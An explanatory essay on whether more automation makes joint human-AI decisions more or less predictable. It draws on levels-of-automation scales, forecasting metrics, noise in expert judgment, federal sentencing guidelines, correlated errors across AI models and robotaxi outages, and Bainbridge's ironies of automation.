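# How the level of automation affects the predictability of joint human-AI decisions

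## Levels of automation and the meaning of predictability

People now make many decisions together with automated systems. A radiologist reads a scan on which software has already marked suspicious areas, and a bank clerk approves or refuses a loan after a model has scored the applicant. Designers have to choose how much of a given task the system does without the person, which engineers call the level of automation. The system may only supply information, it may act alone while somebody watches, or its role may fall somewhere in between.

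The choice of how much to automate affects how well anyone can foresee the joint outcome, meaning the result of a decision to which both the person and the system contributed or could have contributed. Researchers disagree about the direction of the effect. Some expect more automation to make results steadier, since software does not get tired or change its standards from one day to the next. Others point out that people who have handed over most of a task cope badly when the machine fails, so failures become rarer but worse. Some attribute unpredictability to the sharing of the task itself, and others think the level of automation matters less than whether person and machine can anticipate each other. Part of this dispute is about facts, but "more automation" and "unpredictable" each have several meanings, and some of the disagreement disappears once those meanings are distinguished.

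### Levels, stages and degree of automation

The best-known scale of automation comes from undersea robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Nobody at that time could build a machine to do such work unaided, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, recount, so the two engineers looked for ways to gain some of the benefits of autonomy without the whole of it. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* gives another motive: the popular notion of the day was that a system was either automated or it was not. Against this they set out ten levels. In the condensed form that most later authors reproduce, they run roughly like this:

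1. The person does everything and the computer gives no help.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. It cuts the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion once the person approves.
6. It announces what it is about to do and leaves the person a limited time to veto.
7. It acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. It acts, and reports if the person asks.
9. It acts, and reports only when its own rules call for a report.
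10. It acts alone and takes no account of the person.

The condensed list omits useful detail from the original table, which ran to three pages. The table had one column for the person's part and another for the computer's, with arrows between them to show which step depended on which. Its title also limited it to a "single elemental decisive step", so level 10 meant full automation of one step, but later authors applied it to whole jobs. Johnson and colleagues illustrate the problem with the driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a competition run by the American defence research agency DARPA. The cars were "fully autonomous" at following a given course, yet might have been far from autonomous at fetching groceries. Almost any machine is fully autonomous if the task is defined narrowly enough, so a level of automation has to be assigned to a machine and a task together.

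The ten levels mostly concern choosing an action, but a system can also help before and after that choice. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

Suppose a hospital installs software to catch sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The least automated version monitors patients' pulse, temperature and blood tests and flags anyone with abnormal readings. A doctor then works out the cause and decides what to do. A more automated version also gives a diagnosis, the next recommends an antibiotic and a dose, and the most automated version starts the infusion pump itself. The level of automation can also vary within each of these stages. For example,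 software that helps choose a drug may list every suitable antibiotic or name just one.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, combine level and stage into the degree of automation. They assume that, other things equal, the degree is higher when the level at a given stage is higher or when the automation is at a later stage. A system with higher levels at more of the stages therefore has a higher degree of automation. In the table below, 0 means the person does the stage, 1 means the software helps at a low level, and 2 means it works at a high level.

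| Version of the hospital software | Gathers information | Analyses it | Chooses the action | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags the patient | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags and diagnoses | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Flags, diagnoses and recommends treatment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Does all this and starts the treatment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Flags, leaves diagnosis to the doctor, then lists possible treatments | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

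The versions in the upper four rows can be ranked by how automated they are, because each does everything the version above it does and something more. The version in the bottom row, which lists treatments, does not fit this order. It has a low level of automation at a later stage, while the version that flags and diagnoses has a high level at an early stage. Adding up the levels gives 4 for the diagnosing version and 3 for the one that lists treatments, but this assumes that a step in diagnosis counts for as much as a step in choosing treatment. If a step in choosing treatment counts three times as much, the totals become 4 and 5, and the order reverses. The two versions cannot be ranked because there is no agreed way to set these weights.

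For the same reason, the degree of automation is only a rank order without units, even where it applies. The move from flagging to diagnosing may be a larger or smaller change than the move from diagnosing to recommending, so a claim such as "each extra degree halves the uncertainty" has no definite meaning. An experiment can still establish whether outcomes became easier or harder to predict as designers moved up one particular sequence of levels.

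Johnson and colleagues go further and deny that even the ten levels are in a true order. Software that only lists options, rather than selecting one, may still determine the decision if it filters the list and the doctor has no other way to learn what was left off. They also consider a system close to level 6, which picks an action and warns the person in time to stop it. Its level makes it semi-autonomous, but it is fully autonomous in the sense that it can do every part of the task work, and not autonomous at all in the sense that it does so only at a person's request.

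*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert review by the US National Academies, sets out the reply to such criticism. Defenders of the levels, among them David Kaber and Mica Endsley, say that a scale gives "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning and lets experimenters vary automation systematically and measure the effects on workload and performance. The level can also change during use. A collision-avoidance system on American fighter aircraft leaves the flying to the pilot until a crash into terrain is imminent, then takes over the controls. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* adds that the original paper never intended the levels as guidance for design. The National Academies use "level" and "degree" as synonyms, but the terms are better kept apart because most of the experiments compare systems that differ in stage as well as level. The critics are right that a number from one to ten does little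 to show who determines the result, which matters especially for predictability. Still, when one system does everything another does and more, comparing their levels remains fairly sound despite the critics' objections.

### A definition of predictability

"Predictable" also needs a definition. The most careful one is in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper from research groups in Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere that proposes making the forecasting of AI outcomes its own field. It starts by specifying what to forecast, which is a measurable result, such as whether the treatment was correct or the patient came to no harm. The machine's exact behaviour matters only as far as it affects that result.

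A system's behaviour can be easy to predict even when its results are not. If the sepsis software flagged every patient, anyone could predict what it would do. But predicting which flags would be correct would still require knowing which patients have sepsis, which is the problem the software was meant to solve.

The definition itself has a few ingredients. There is an outcome V, which will turn out to have some value v. There is a history H: the cases, the systems and the people who use them, along with earlier outputs and how they turned out. A predictor looks at the history and assigns probabilities p̂ to the possible outcomes. Predictors come in families, F, limited by a budget of data, computing power or time. Finally a scoring rule, S, compares the forecast with what happened and gives a penalty. The unpredictability Q is then the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family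 can reach:

Q = min over p̂ in F of E[ S( p̂(V | H), v ) ]

The scoring rule has to be "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty by stating the true probabilities. The Brier score is a common choice for an outcome that either happens or does not. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect forecast scores 0.

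*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the example of a biased coin that lands heads with probability 0.7. A forecaster who knows this probability predicts 0.7 every time. The penalty is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 when the coin lands heads and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 when it lands tails, so the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Any other forecast does worse on average. Always predicting 0.9, for example, gives an average penalty of 0.25, as does always predicting 0.5. No forecaster can average below 0.21 as long as the toss itself stays random. Statisticians call this remaining uncertainty aleatoric.

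As with the coin, the floor is 0.21 for a diagnostic system that is right for 70% of patients if nothing distinguishes the patients it gets wrong. But if it errs exactly on those who take a certain heart drug, anyone with the drug chart can forecast every error, and the score falls to zero even though the accuracy is still 70%. The paper illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with an average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding and another as fog gets thicker, and a simple formula with a single variable forecasts either quite well. Two more need both variables. For the last two, no simple pattern of bends and fog gives good forecasts, so a passenger trying to predict how the system will perform on tomorrow's trip has little useful information beyond the average.

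How well an AI agent's success can be predicted depends on what the forecaster knows. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports results from Burnell and colleagues (2022), who forecast whether AI agents would succeed at navigation tasks in the Animal-AI Olympics competition. Always betting on the more common result gave a Brier score of 0.453. Using the overall success rate as the probability improved the score to 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate improved it to 0.176. A model that knew which agent was playing and the size, distance and position of the reward reached 0.154. Adding all the other task features improved this only to 0.148. The agents were the same throughout, so the differences came from the predictors. Unpredictability in this sense is relative to a family of predictors, and a claim that a system is unpredictable is incomplete unless it specifies who is predicting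 and with what information.

The score also does not measure quality. A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, because the forecast "it will fail" is right every time, and its Q is zero, the same as for a system that always succeeds. Making joint decisions uniformly bad would therefore be an easy way to make them more predictable. In the same contest, the agent Sparklemotion was more accurate than the agent Juohmaru but much harder to predict, and according to the paper, the weaker agent could be preferable. Anyone who wants results that are both good and predictable has to track quality and predictability separately, or look for the validity envelope, which is the set of conditions in which acceptable performance can be forecast with small error.

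### Four things that "unpredictable" can mean

In the literature on people and automation, "predictability" covers at least four complaints, and changing the level of automation can ease some while making others worse.

One is variation between cases, where the joint outcome is good for some patients and bad for others. The drug chart showed that such variation can be predictable. It hinders prediction when the features that separate the good cases from the bad are unknown, or when the person who needs them cannot see them in time.

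Another complaint is that decisions vary between people. Two doctors may get the same recommendation for the same patient, and only one follows it. In an extreme case, one doctor on a ward accepts every recommendation, another accepts none, and they work equal numbers of shifts. A forecaster with the roster can predict perfectly whether the staff will follow the next recommendation, for a Brier score of 0. Without the roster, the best forecast is 0.5 each time, for a score of 0.25, and no yes-or-no event has a higher best achievable expected score. Researchers who study judgment call this kind of unwanted variation noise, a term that also covers one person's variation from day to day. Automation that takes the doctors out of the decision removes the variation between them, but it does not necessarily improve the patient's outcome.

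"Unpredictable" may also refer to rare extreme results, and here the Brier score can mislead. Suppose one system errs with one patient in ten, and each error adds one day in hospital. Another errs with one patient in a thousand, and each error adds a hundred days. The average harm is the same, a tenth of a day per patient. If we predict only whether the system will err, the best possible Brier scores are 0.09 for the first system and about 0.001 for the second, so the second looks about ninety times more predictable. If we instead predict how many extra days the next patient will spend in hospital, and score the prediction by squared error, the best possible scores are 0.09 and about 10, so the second looks over a hundred times less predictable. Both calculations are correct, so a researcher who counts errors and one who measures damage can study the same two systems and report opposite effects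 of automation. This probably explains some of the disagreement in the field.

Finally, people often call an outcome unpredictable when they mean only that a particular observer did not expect it. Whether the observer expects it depends on what they know as well as on how the system behaves. For example, a pattern may be clear in the test data but unknown to the nurse on the night shift. Telling the nurse about the pattern may be enough to let them anticipate it, without any change to the system.

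Under each of these meanings, predictability depends on whether one counts single decisions or totals over many decisions. A single toss of the 0.7 coin is hard to predict, but ten thousand tosses will give within about 90 of 7,000 heads 95% of the time. A hospital can likewise have a very steady yearly error rate even if no one foresaw the individual errors. This calculation assumes that the tosses are independent. If many decisions pass through one model with one flaw, the errors may occur together, which makes the yearly total less steady than in the coin example.

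### Who is predicting

Several people usually have an interest in predicting a joint decision, and they have different information. The operator, in this case the doctor, sees the patient and the software's output, but has perhaps seen only a few dozen earlier cases. The designer has test results from thousands of cases but knows nothing about this patient or who will be on duty. An overseer, such as a hospital board or a regulator, mostly needs rates over many patients and the chance of a disaster. The patient, who has the most at stake, usually has the least information. Raising the level of automation can make the decision easier to predict for some of these people and harder for others. If the software starts treatment itself, the designer no longer has to guess how doctors will respond to its advice, but the doctor may lose the up-to-date knowledge of the patient that made it possible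 to foresee a bad turn.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes forecasts made before the system runs from those made after it has produced an output but before anyone acts on it. The later forecast is easier. A doctor who reviews a recommendation is making this kind of forecast, since approving the recommendation amounts to predicting that it is right. The value of keeping a person in the decision depends heavily on how accurate that prediction is, and the evidence in the paper is discouraging. Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that language models tend to get wrong the questions that people rate as difficult, so human judgments of difficulty can help predict errors. But people made poor use of those judgments when they had to spot and reject wrong answers.

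A system can also forecast its own chance of success, or a separate model can learn to do so from records of past performance. An earlier experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2022), also described in the paper, compared the two approaches on four versions of the language model GPT-3, which had to put messy data into a standard format. The models' own confidence gave Brier scores between 0.096 and 0.122. A small separate predictor did slightly worse, between 0.125 and 0.144, but it could give its forecast before anyone ran the large model. The models are old and the task was narrow, but the results show that an outcome can be fairly predictable to one party and much less so to another who works with the same system.

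For questions of liability, the paper suggests asking whether any available and conceivable diligent method could have predicted the harm. Harm may then count as predictable even if nobody present predicted it. This standard is stricter than asking what the operator expected, and it becomes stricter as forecasting methods improve.

This leaves open whether the forecast should cover only the software or also the people who use it. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, start with the software. They define predictability as the degree to which one can answer the question of what an AI system will do, and the "predictability problem" as the risk that one cannot. The problem includes correct outcomes, since a system may do something that follows properly from its design but that nobody wanted or could have foreseen when they put it to use. They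 argue that design, development and deployment involve so many steps that no one can account for every source of error or unexpected behaviour in advance.

Taddeo and colleagues' main recommendation, however, is that governance should centre on human-machine teams instead of AI systems alone, with shared standards for how to put such teams together and procedures to audit them. They wrote for national security bodies, but the reasoning also applies to the hospital. A laboratory test of the sepsis software can show how often its recommendations are right, but not how often the doctors on a given ward will follow the right ones and reject the wrong ones, and the patient's treatment depends on both. The formal definition already allows for this because it bases forecasts on a history that includes the users as well as the cases and the systems. Two hospitals can run identical software at the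 same level of automation, each requiring a doctor's approval, yet outcomes can be easy to predict in one and hard to predict in the other because the doctors differ.

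## The case that automation removes human inconsistency

When the same software produces different results in two hospitals because the doctors differ, one remedy is to leave less of the decision to the doctors. Supporters of this remedy point out that professionals often disagree about the same case, and that one professional may judge it differently the second time. A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same facts. They argue that each shift of discretion from the person to the rule therefore narrows the spread of results, making the next result easier to predict. Most of the evidence comes from simple formulas and is decades older than current AI. It only partly applies to current AI, since some systems give different answers to the same input.

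### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl opened the debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He gathered studies that compared forecasts by experts, who weighed the information informally, with forecasts of the same outcomes by formulas. Meehl scored one study in favour of the experts, but its statistics turned out to be inflated and it should have counted as a tie. In all the others, the formula did at least as well as the experts, even though many formulas were far from optimal and some experts had information that the formula lacked.

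Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces one of Meehl's examples, about prisoners on parole. The sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each man, such as his crime, his age and the length of his sentence, and counted how many favoured success and how many favoured failure. When the count predicted success, it was right 76% of the time, slightly worse than two prison psychiatrists, who were right 85% and 80% of the time. When it predicted failure, it was right 69% of the time, compared with only 30% and 51% for the psychiatrists. The psychiatrists could also call a case "doubtful", and Burgess did not record how many they set aside, so the cases they did judge may have been easier.

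Formulas often win these contests, but the results don't show why. A formula might weigh the facts better than the expert does, or it might use much the same weights and apply them more consistently. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, separated the two explanations by building a mathematical model of the expert. To build such a model, a researcher records many of an expert's past judgments, works out what weight the expert seems to give each fact, and then uses those weights to make forecasts. Goldberg asked under what conditions the model would predict better than the expert it was based on.

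A little algebra gives the main condition. Write the expert's rating as J = M + R, where M is what the expert's usual weights would give and R is whatever is left over in that case. If R has nothing to do with the outcome, then

correlation of J with the outcome = correlation of M with the outcome × (standard deviation of M ÷ standard deviation of J)

Suppose M correlates 0.30 with the outcome and its standard deviation is 0.8 times that of J. The expert's own ratings then correlate only 0.24 with the outcome. Although everything in the model came from the expert, it predicts better because it leaves out the part of the ratings that varied for no good reason. The expert can still predict better than the model if R contains real insight, for example when the expert notices something the formula doesn't include. Meehl expected a formula to predict better than beginners reading personality tests,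 but he thought skilled clinicians would recognise patterns that a weighted sum cannot represent.

The evidence was mostly against him. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, noted that human judges had predicted less accurately than both formulas fitted to real outcomes and formulas fitted only to the judges' own past predictions. In those tasks, at least, the part of the judges' predictions that the second kind of formula didn't capture was mostly noise. Dawes also argued that even formulas with random weights do better than real judges, provided that each fact is coded so that higher values predict higher outcomes.

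Dawes returned to the subject in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making*. An "improper" model is one whose weights are set by a non-optimal method, such as making them all equal. In one example, a university admissions committee's average rating of a student correlated 0.19 with the ratings teaching staff later gave the student. A formula explained four times as much of the variation in the later ratings, which means a correlation of about 0.38. But Dawes stressed that both correlations are low, and even the formula leaves about 86% of the variation unexplained.

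### Bias, noise and how to measure them

Unreliability of this kind is the noise in the title of Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* (2021). Wladawsky-Berger (2021) quotes an essay in which they separate noise from bias with the example of a bathroom scale. A scale that reads too high on average is biased, and one that shows a different weight each time somebody steps on it within a minute is noisy. The two kinds of error combine in a simple way:

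mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose four insurance adjusters estimate a claim that will end up costing $100,000, and their estimates, in thousands, are 90, 100, 120 and 130. The errors are −10, 0, 20 and 30, and their squares average 350. The average error is 10, so bias² is 100. The estimates lie 20, 10, 10 and 20 away from their average of 110, so noise² is 250. Bias² and noise² add up to 350, the average squared error.

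If the insurer replaces the adjusters with a formula that always gives 110, the noise disappears and the mean squared error falls from 350 to 100, even though the formula is as biased as the adjusters were. With a formula that always gives 120, the error rises to 400. Removing noise reduces the error only if it does not add too much bias. In this example, the formula's bias must be below about 18.7, the square root of 350.

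In the same example, the best guess for a customer who does not know which adjuster will get the file is 110, and the expected squared error of that guess is 250, which equals the noise². With either formula the forecast error is zero, even though the formula that always gives 120 is less accurate than the adjusters were. The view that automation removes inconsistency is therefore safest as a claim that decisions become easier to predict, not that they become more accurate.

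Kahneman and colleagues divide noise into types, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* explains with examples. Level noise is a difference between people's averages. If one judge gives four years for a fraud and eight for a robbery, and a second gives six and ten, the second is two years harsher in each case. Pattern noise is disagreement about particular cases. A third judge who gives eight years for the fraud and four for the robbery is as harsh on average as the first, but they differ by four years in each case. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on two days.

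A formula that makes the whole decision removes all three types of noise. A formula that only limits or informs the decision may remove some types and leave others. For instance, a cap on prison sentences would restrain the harshest judges but would not reduce disagreements below the cap. Advice reduces noise only among those who take it, and judges differ a good deal in how often they override a risk score.

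To measure noise, researchers run what Daniel Kahneman called a noise audit, in which many professionals judge the same case independently. The audit measures only how much their judgments vary, so nobody needs to know the right answer. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) describes an early audit in the federal courts of the Second Circuit, which includes New York. The organisers sent identical reports on convicted offenders to 50 district judges and asked each for a sentence. In one case the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient chose 3 years. The spread did not come from a few eccentric judges, and long-serving judges were no more consistent with their colleagues than new ones. Judges who had experience of discussing each sentence with two others before deciding were not visibly more consistent either.

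A 1981 study asked 208 federal judges to set sentences, and Kahneman said in an interview with the bank UBS that their sentences for a single case ranged from 15 days to 15 years. Judgments also vary between people outside the courts. Two interviewers who see the same candidates on the same hiring panel disagree about the best one roughly a quarter of the time, and radiologists' false-alarm rates on healthy cases range from 1% to 64%.

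The extremes grow with the number of people in the audit, so they are a poor guide to how much two typical judges differ. Judges may also take less care when sentencing imaginary offenders on paper than they would in court. To learn how much a rule reduces noise in practice, researchers need to compare real decisions made with and without it.

### The federal sentencing guidelines

American federal courts provide such a comparison. Before 1987 a federal judge could choose almost any sentence up to the legal maximum, and higher courts rarely interfered. Congress, alarmed partly by the audit of 1974, set up a Sentencing Commission to write binding guidelines, which took effect in November 1987. Anderson and colleagues describe the result as a grid of 258 boxes, with the offender's criminal record on one axis and the seriousness of the offence on the other. Each box gave a range of months, with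 a maximum about 25% above the minimum, and the judge could go outside it only for limited reasons. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, and made them advisory. Two more rulings in December 2007, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, gave judges still more freedom to depart from them.

The US federal sentencing guidelines were a paper formula that officials worked out for each offender from a complicated rulebook. They didn't involve AI, but they are useful evidence on automation because the formula bound judges from 1987 and only advised them after 2005. Such changes in both directions are rare. If discretion causes the differences between judges' sentences, those differences should have shrunk after 1987 and grown again after 2005.

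Researchers can test this because many courthouses assign cases to judges at random. Over a few hundred cases, two judges in the same courthouse should get a similar mix of crimes and offenders, so a lasting gap between their average sentences must come mainly from the judges. Anderson and colleagues used this method to study the first change. They estimated that the expected difference between two typical judges fell from 17% of the average sentence (4.9 months) in 1986–87 to 11% (3.9 months) in 1988–93. The drop is about a third in relative terms but only a fifth in months, because sentences also became longer. Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback found that the judge's identity accounted for 2.32% of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24% in 1994–95.

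Yang (2013), in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?*, studied the second change by linking federal sentences from 2000 to 2009 to the judges who imposed them. She tested whether each courthouse assigned cases at random by checking that its judges saw defendants of similar age, sex, race and education, and dropped the courthouses that failed. This left about 270,000 cases in 163 courthouses. A judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after *Gall* and *Kimbrough*. Yang's published article, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), covers almost 400,000 defendants and also finds that differences between judges doubled.

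The gap opened gradually. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compares 413 judges in 30 cities from 2005 to 2017 by how far their sentences were, on average, above or below the bottom of the guideline range. The gap between the highest and lowest judge in a city averaged 18.2 percentage points up to December 2007, 23.7 points from then until 2011, and 27.6 points after that. All three periods come after *Booker*, so these figures cannot show the effect of the ruling itself, but they suggest that the old rule's influence faded slowly. Yang found that judges appointed after *Booker* followed the guidelines less closely than colleagues who had once had to obey them, which would help explain the slow change.

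Judges also differed in how they used their new freedom, which the average does not show. Yang recounts that in one Boston courthouse some judges continued to sentence below the range in about 16% of cases, while others raised their rate to as much as 53%. *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges*, an analysis by TRAC, a research centre at Syracuse University, covers 873 judges from 2016 to 2020. The judges' median sentences differed by more than 60 months in five of the 159 courthouses and did not differ at all in seven. All of these judges had the same advisory formula, so a forecaster would also need to know which judge was sentencing, just as with the doctors' roster.

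This is the best evidence for the view, since the spread moved in the expected direction both times, but it has weaknesses. Each change applied to all federal judges at once, so there is no unaffected group to compare them with. Congress also began passing laws with high minimum sentences in the mid-1980s, which may explain part of the first narrowing. The studies also compare judges' averages, so they mainly detect level noise. A judge who is harsh on fraud and lenient on robbery can have the same average as a colleague with the opposite habits. This is probably one reason the noise audits, which compare judges case by case, show disagreements much larger than a few months.

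A more serious difficulty for this view is that discretion can move to another part of the process. Under strict sentencing rules, the sentence depends heavily on the charge, which the prosecutor chooses. Anderson and colleagues give the example of one prosecutor who brings a charge that carries at least ten years, where another would charge the same defendant in a way that leads to five. They did not measure this variation but warned that the guidelines might have made it worse. Yang found signs that prosecutors brought charges with minimum sentences selectively, depending on the judge. A rule can thus make one step of a decision uniform while the final result still varies with whoever supplies the rule's inputs. The same could happen with the sepsis software if nurses record symptoms differently.

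Uniform sentences can also be unfair. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the guidelines may have produced "unwarranted uniformity", meaning equal sentences for people who deserved different ones. These errors come from the formula, so all judges who must follow it make the same ones.

### Errors that coincide

That last problem leads to the main objection to this view. The comparisons so far concern how much single decisions differ, such as one judge's sentence from another's or one adjuster's estimate from another's. Over thousands of decisions, replacing many people with one system can make the total vary more, because the errors may no longer cancel out.

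The effect is easy to calculate. Take n decisions, each with an error whose standard deviation is σ, and let any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum has n terms of σ², one for each decision, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ÷ n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

Suppose a bank must value 100 houses before lending against them. It can send 100 valuers, whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10 (in thousands of dollars). Or it can use one model, whose errors have a standard deviation of 3 but a correlation of 0.5 between houses, perhaps because its estimate of the state of the local market is wrong. The first row of the table gives the average error with the valuers, and the last row gives it with the model.

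| Who values the 100 houses | σ for one house | ρ between houses | Standard deviation of the average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent valuers | 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Valuers with slightly related errors | 10 | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| One model | 3 | 0.5 | 2.1 |

With the model, each valuation is more than three times steadier, but the total is about twice as uncertain. This helps a homeowner who wants to predict the bank's valuation of one house, but the bank may be worse off. If an average error of more than 4 in either direction would get the bank into trouble, and errors are normally distributed, the chance of this is about one in 16,000 with the independent valuers and about 6% with the model. Valuing more houses doesn't help much with the model. As n grows, the uncertainty in the average error shrinks towards zero with the independent valuers, but with the model it never falls below σ√ρ, which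 is 2.1.

The middle row shows that the result depends heavily on the assumption that people err independently. Valuers who trained at the same schools and read the same market reports will share some of their mistakes. If their errors correlate at just 0.1, the average is less certain with them than with the model. The two are equally uncertain when the valuers' correlation is about 0.036. So the objection to automation holds only where people's errors are nearly independent or the system's shared error is large. An organisation would have to measure both to tell whether automation had made its totals more or less predictable.

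Driverless taxis provide an example of shared errors. One evening in 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the city of Wuhan, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) reports that the police blamed a "system malfunction" without explaining it, and that nobody reported injuries. A hundred taxis with human drivers would not break down in one city on the same evening unless something outside the cars had gone wrong.

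On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and cars run by the American company Waymo got stuck at dark traffic lights. Waymo programs its cars to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but occasionally a car first sends a request for confirmation to a remote human worker. According to the company's account in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions without trouble that day. But they sent so many requests at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the jams. On ordinary days, requests are scattered and a small team can handle them, so a correlation between requests measured on those days would have been too low for the blackout.

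Using several different systems may not solve the problem, because recent work on language models suggests that different systems can share the same faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. This excludes the agreement that any two good models would show simply by being right. Models from the same developer, or built on the same base architecture, agreed more in their mistakes, and so did more accurate models. The paper mentions a less worrying explanation for part of this, which is that some wrong answers are nearly right and better models may be more likely to choose them.

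*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tests three models from different companies, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 forecasting questions. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made no real difference. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters. By the formula above, averaging three models whose errors correlate at 0.77 reduces the typical error by only 8%, compared with 32% for three people whose errors correlate at 0.2.

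That comparison probably overstates the difference between models and people. If all forecasters give an event a 10% chance and it happens, they all err in the same direction, even if they worked independently. Two forecasters who both knew the true probabilities would have perfectly correlated errors. A high correlation is therefore partly a sign of good forecasting on uncertain questions. The figure for people also comes from different research that used different questions. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the exact numbers may not fit newer models, but the link between accuracy and shared mistakes gives no reason to expect better models to err more independently.

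Defenders of automation can fairly reply that a shared error is the easiest kind to correct, because somebody needs to find it only once. In the bank's case, the model's error on each house has a part common to all houses and a part specific to that house, each with a standard deviation of about 2.1. If the bank checks 50 of the model's past valuations against actual sale prices, it can estimate the common part to within about 0.3 and subtract it from every later valuation. The average error over the next 100 houses then has a standard deviation of about 0.4, well below the 1.0 that the independent valuers achieved. Training 100 valuers out of their separate habits would take far more work, and the judges of the Second Circuit give little reason to think that experience or discussion would do it. A company can also update its software everywhere at once. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis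 froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that, in the same month as the blackout, Waymo issued a software recall because some of its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses.

The reply holds only if the shared error stays the same long enough for the correction to work. A model that overvalues houses in a rising market may undervalue them in a falling one, and a correction worked out while prices were rising would then make the error worse. The bank must also be able to find out the right answer. It can check house valuations against sale prices, but it never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. If its model wrongly rejects a certain kind of borrower, the bank's records won't show the error, and every branch will keep repeating it.

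## The case that automation makes failures rarer but worse

A bank can correct its model only after somebody notices the error, and in most automated workplaces the people expected to notice errors are those whose work the system took over. Many engineers and psychologists who study pilots and plant operators think these people are poorly placed to do so. They think more automation improves routine performance, which is how well person and system do together while the automation works as intended, but harms failure performance, which is how well they do when the automation stops or errs. The joint outcome would then be good nearly all the time and occasionally terrible.

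### The tasks that remain for people

The argument goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants and similar industries, with some examples from aircraft. It starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to remove them from the system. The designer automates every task he can, which leaves the operators with an arbitrary collection of tasks that he couldn't automate. Usually they have to watch the automation and take over when it goes wrong, a transfer of control that engineers call a handover.

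Taking over from automation requires skill. When experienced operators move a plant's output to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly. Beginners overshoot and then overcorrect, so the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so someone who ran the plant by hand for years but has since only watched it may control it like a beginner. After a handover, they may cause swings themselves and then be unable to tell easily whether the readings show a fault or the effects of their own corrections. Yet handovers usually happen because something is wrong, and operators then need more than average skill.

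Knowledge of how the plant works fades in the same way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn to diagnose a process mainly by acting on it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the day depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

Operators also need to know what the plant is doing and what it is likely to do next, which human-factors researchers call situation awareness. This takes time to build up, so operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. When an alarm goes off in an automated plant, the operator has no such time and must make the first decisions with very little information.

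People also have trouble monitoring automation. Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect abnormal readings instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators log the readings helps little, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. And if the computer got the job because it can weigh more factors than a person, and do it faster, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them. They can only assess whether a decision looks acceptable, using the judgement that the designer considered inadequate.

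Automatic control can also mask a developing fault. Suppose a cooling pipe leaks slowly and the controller keeps the temperature steady by opening a valve a little further each hour. The temperature display looks normal until the valve is fully open, and by then the leak may be too large to handle. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously rather than degrade gracefully as people do.

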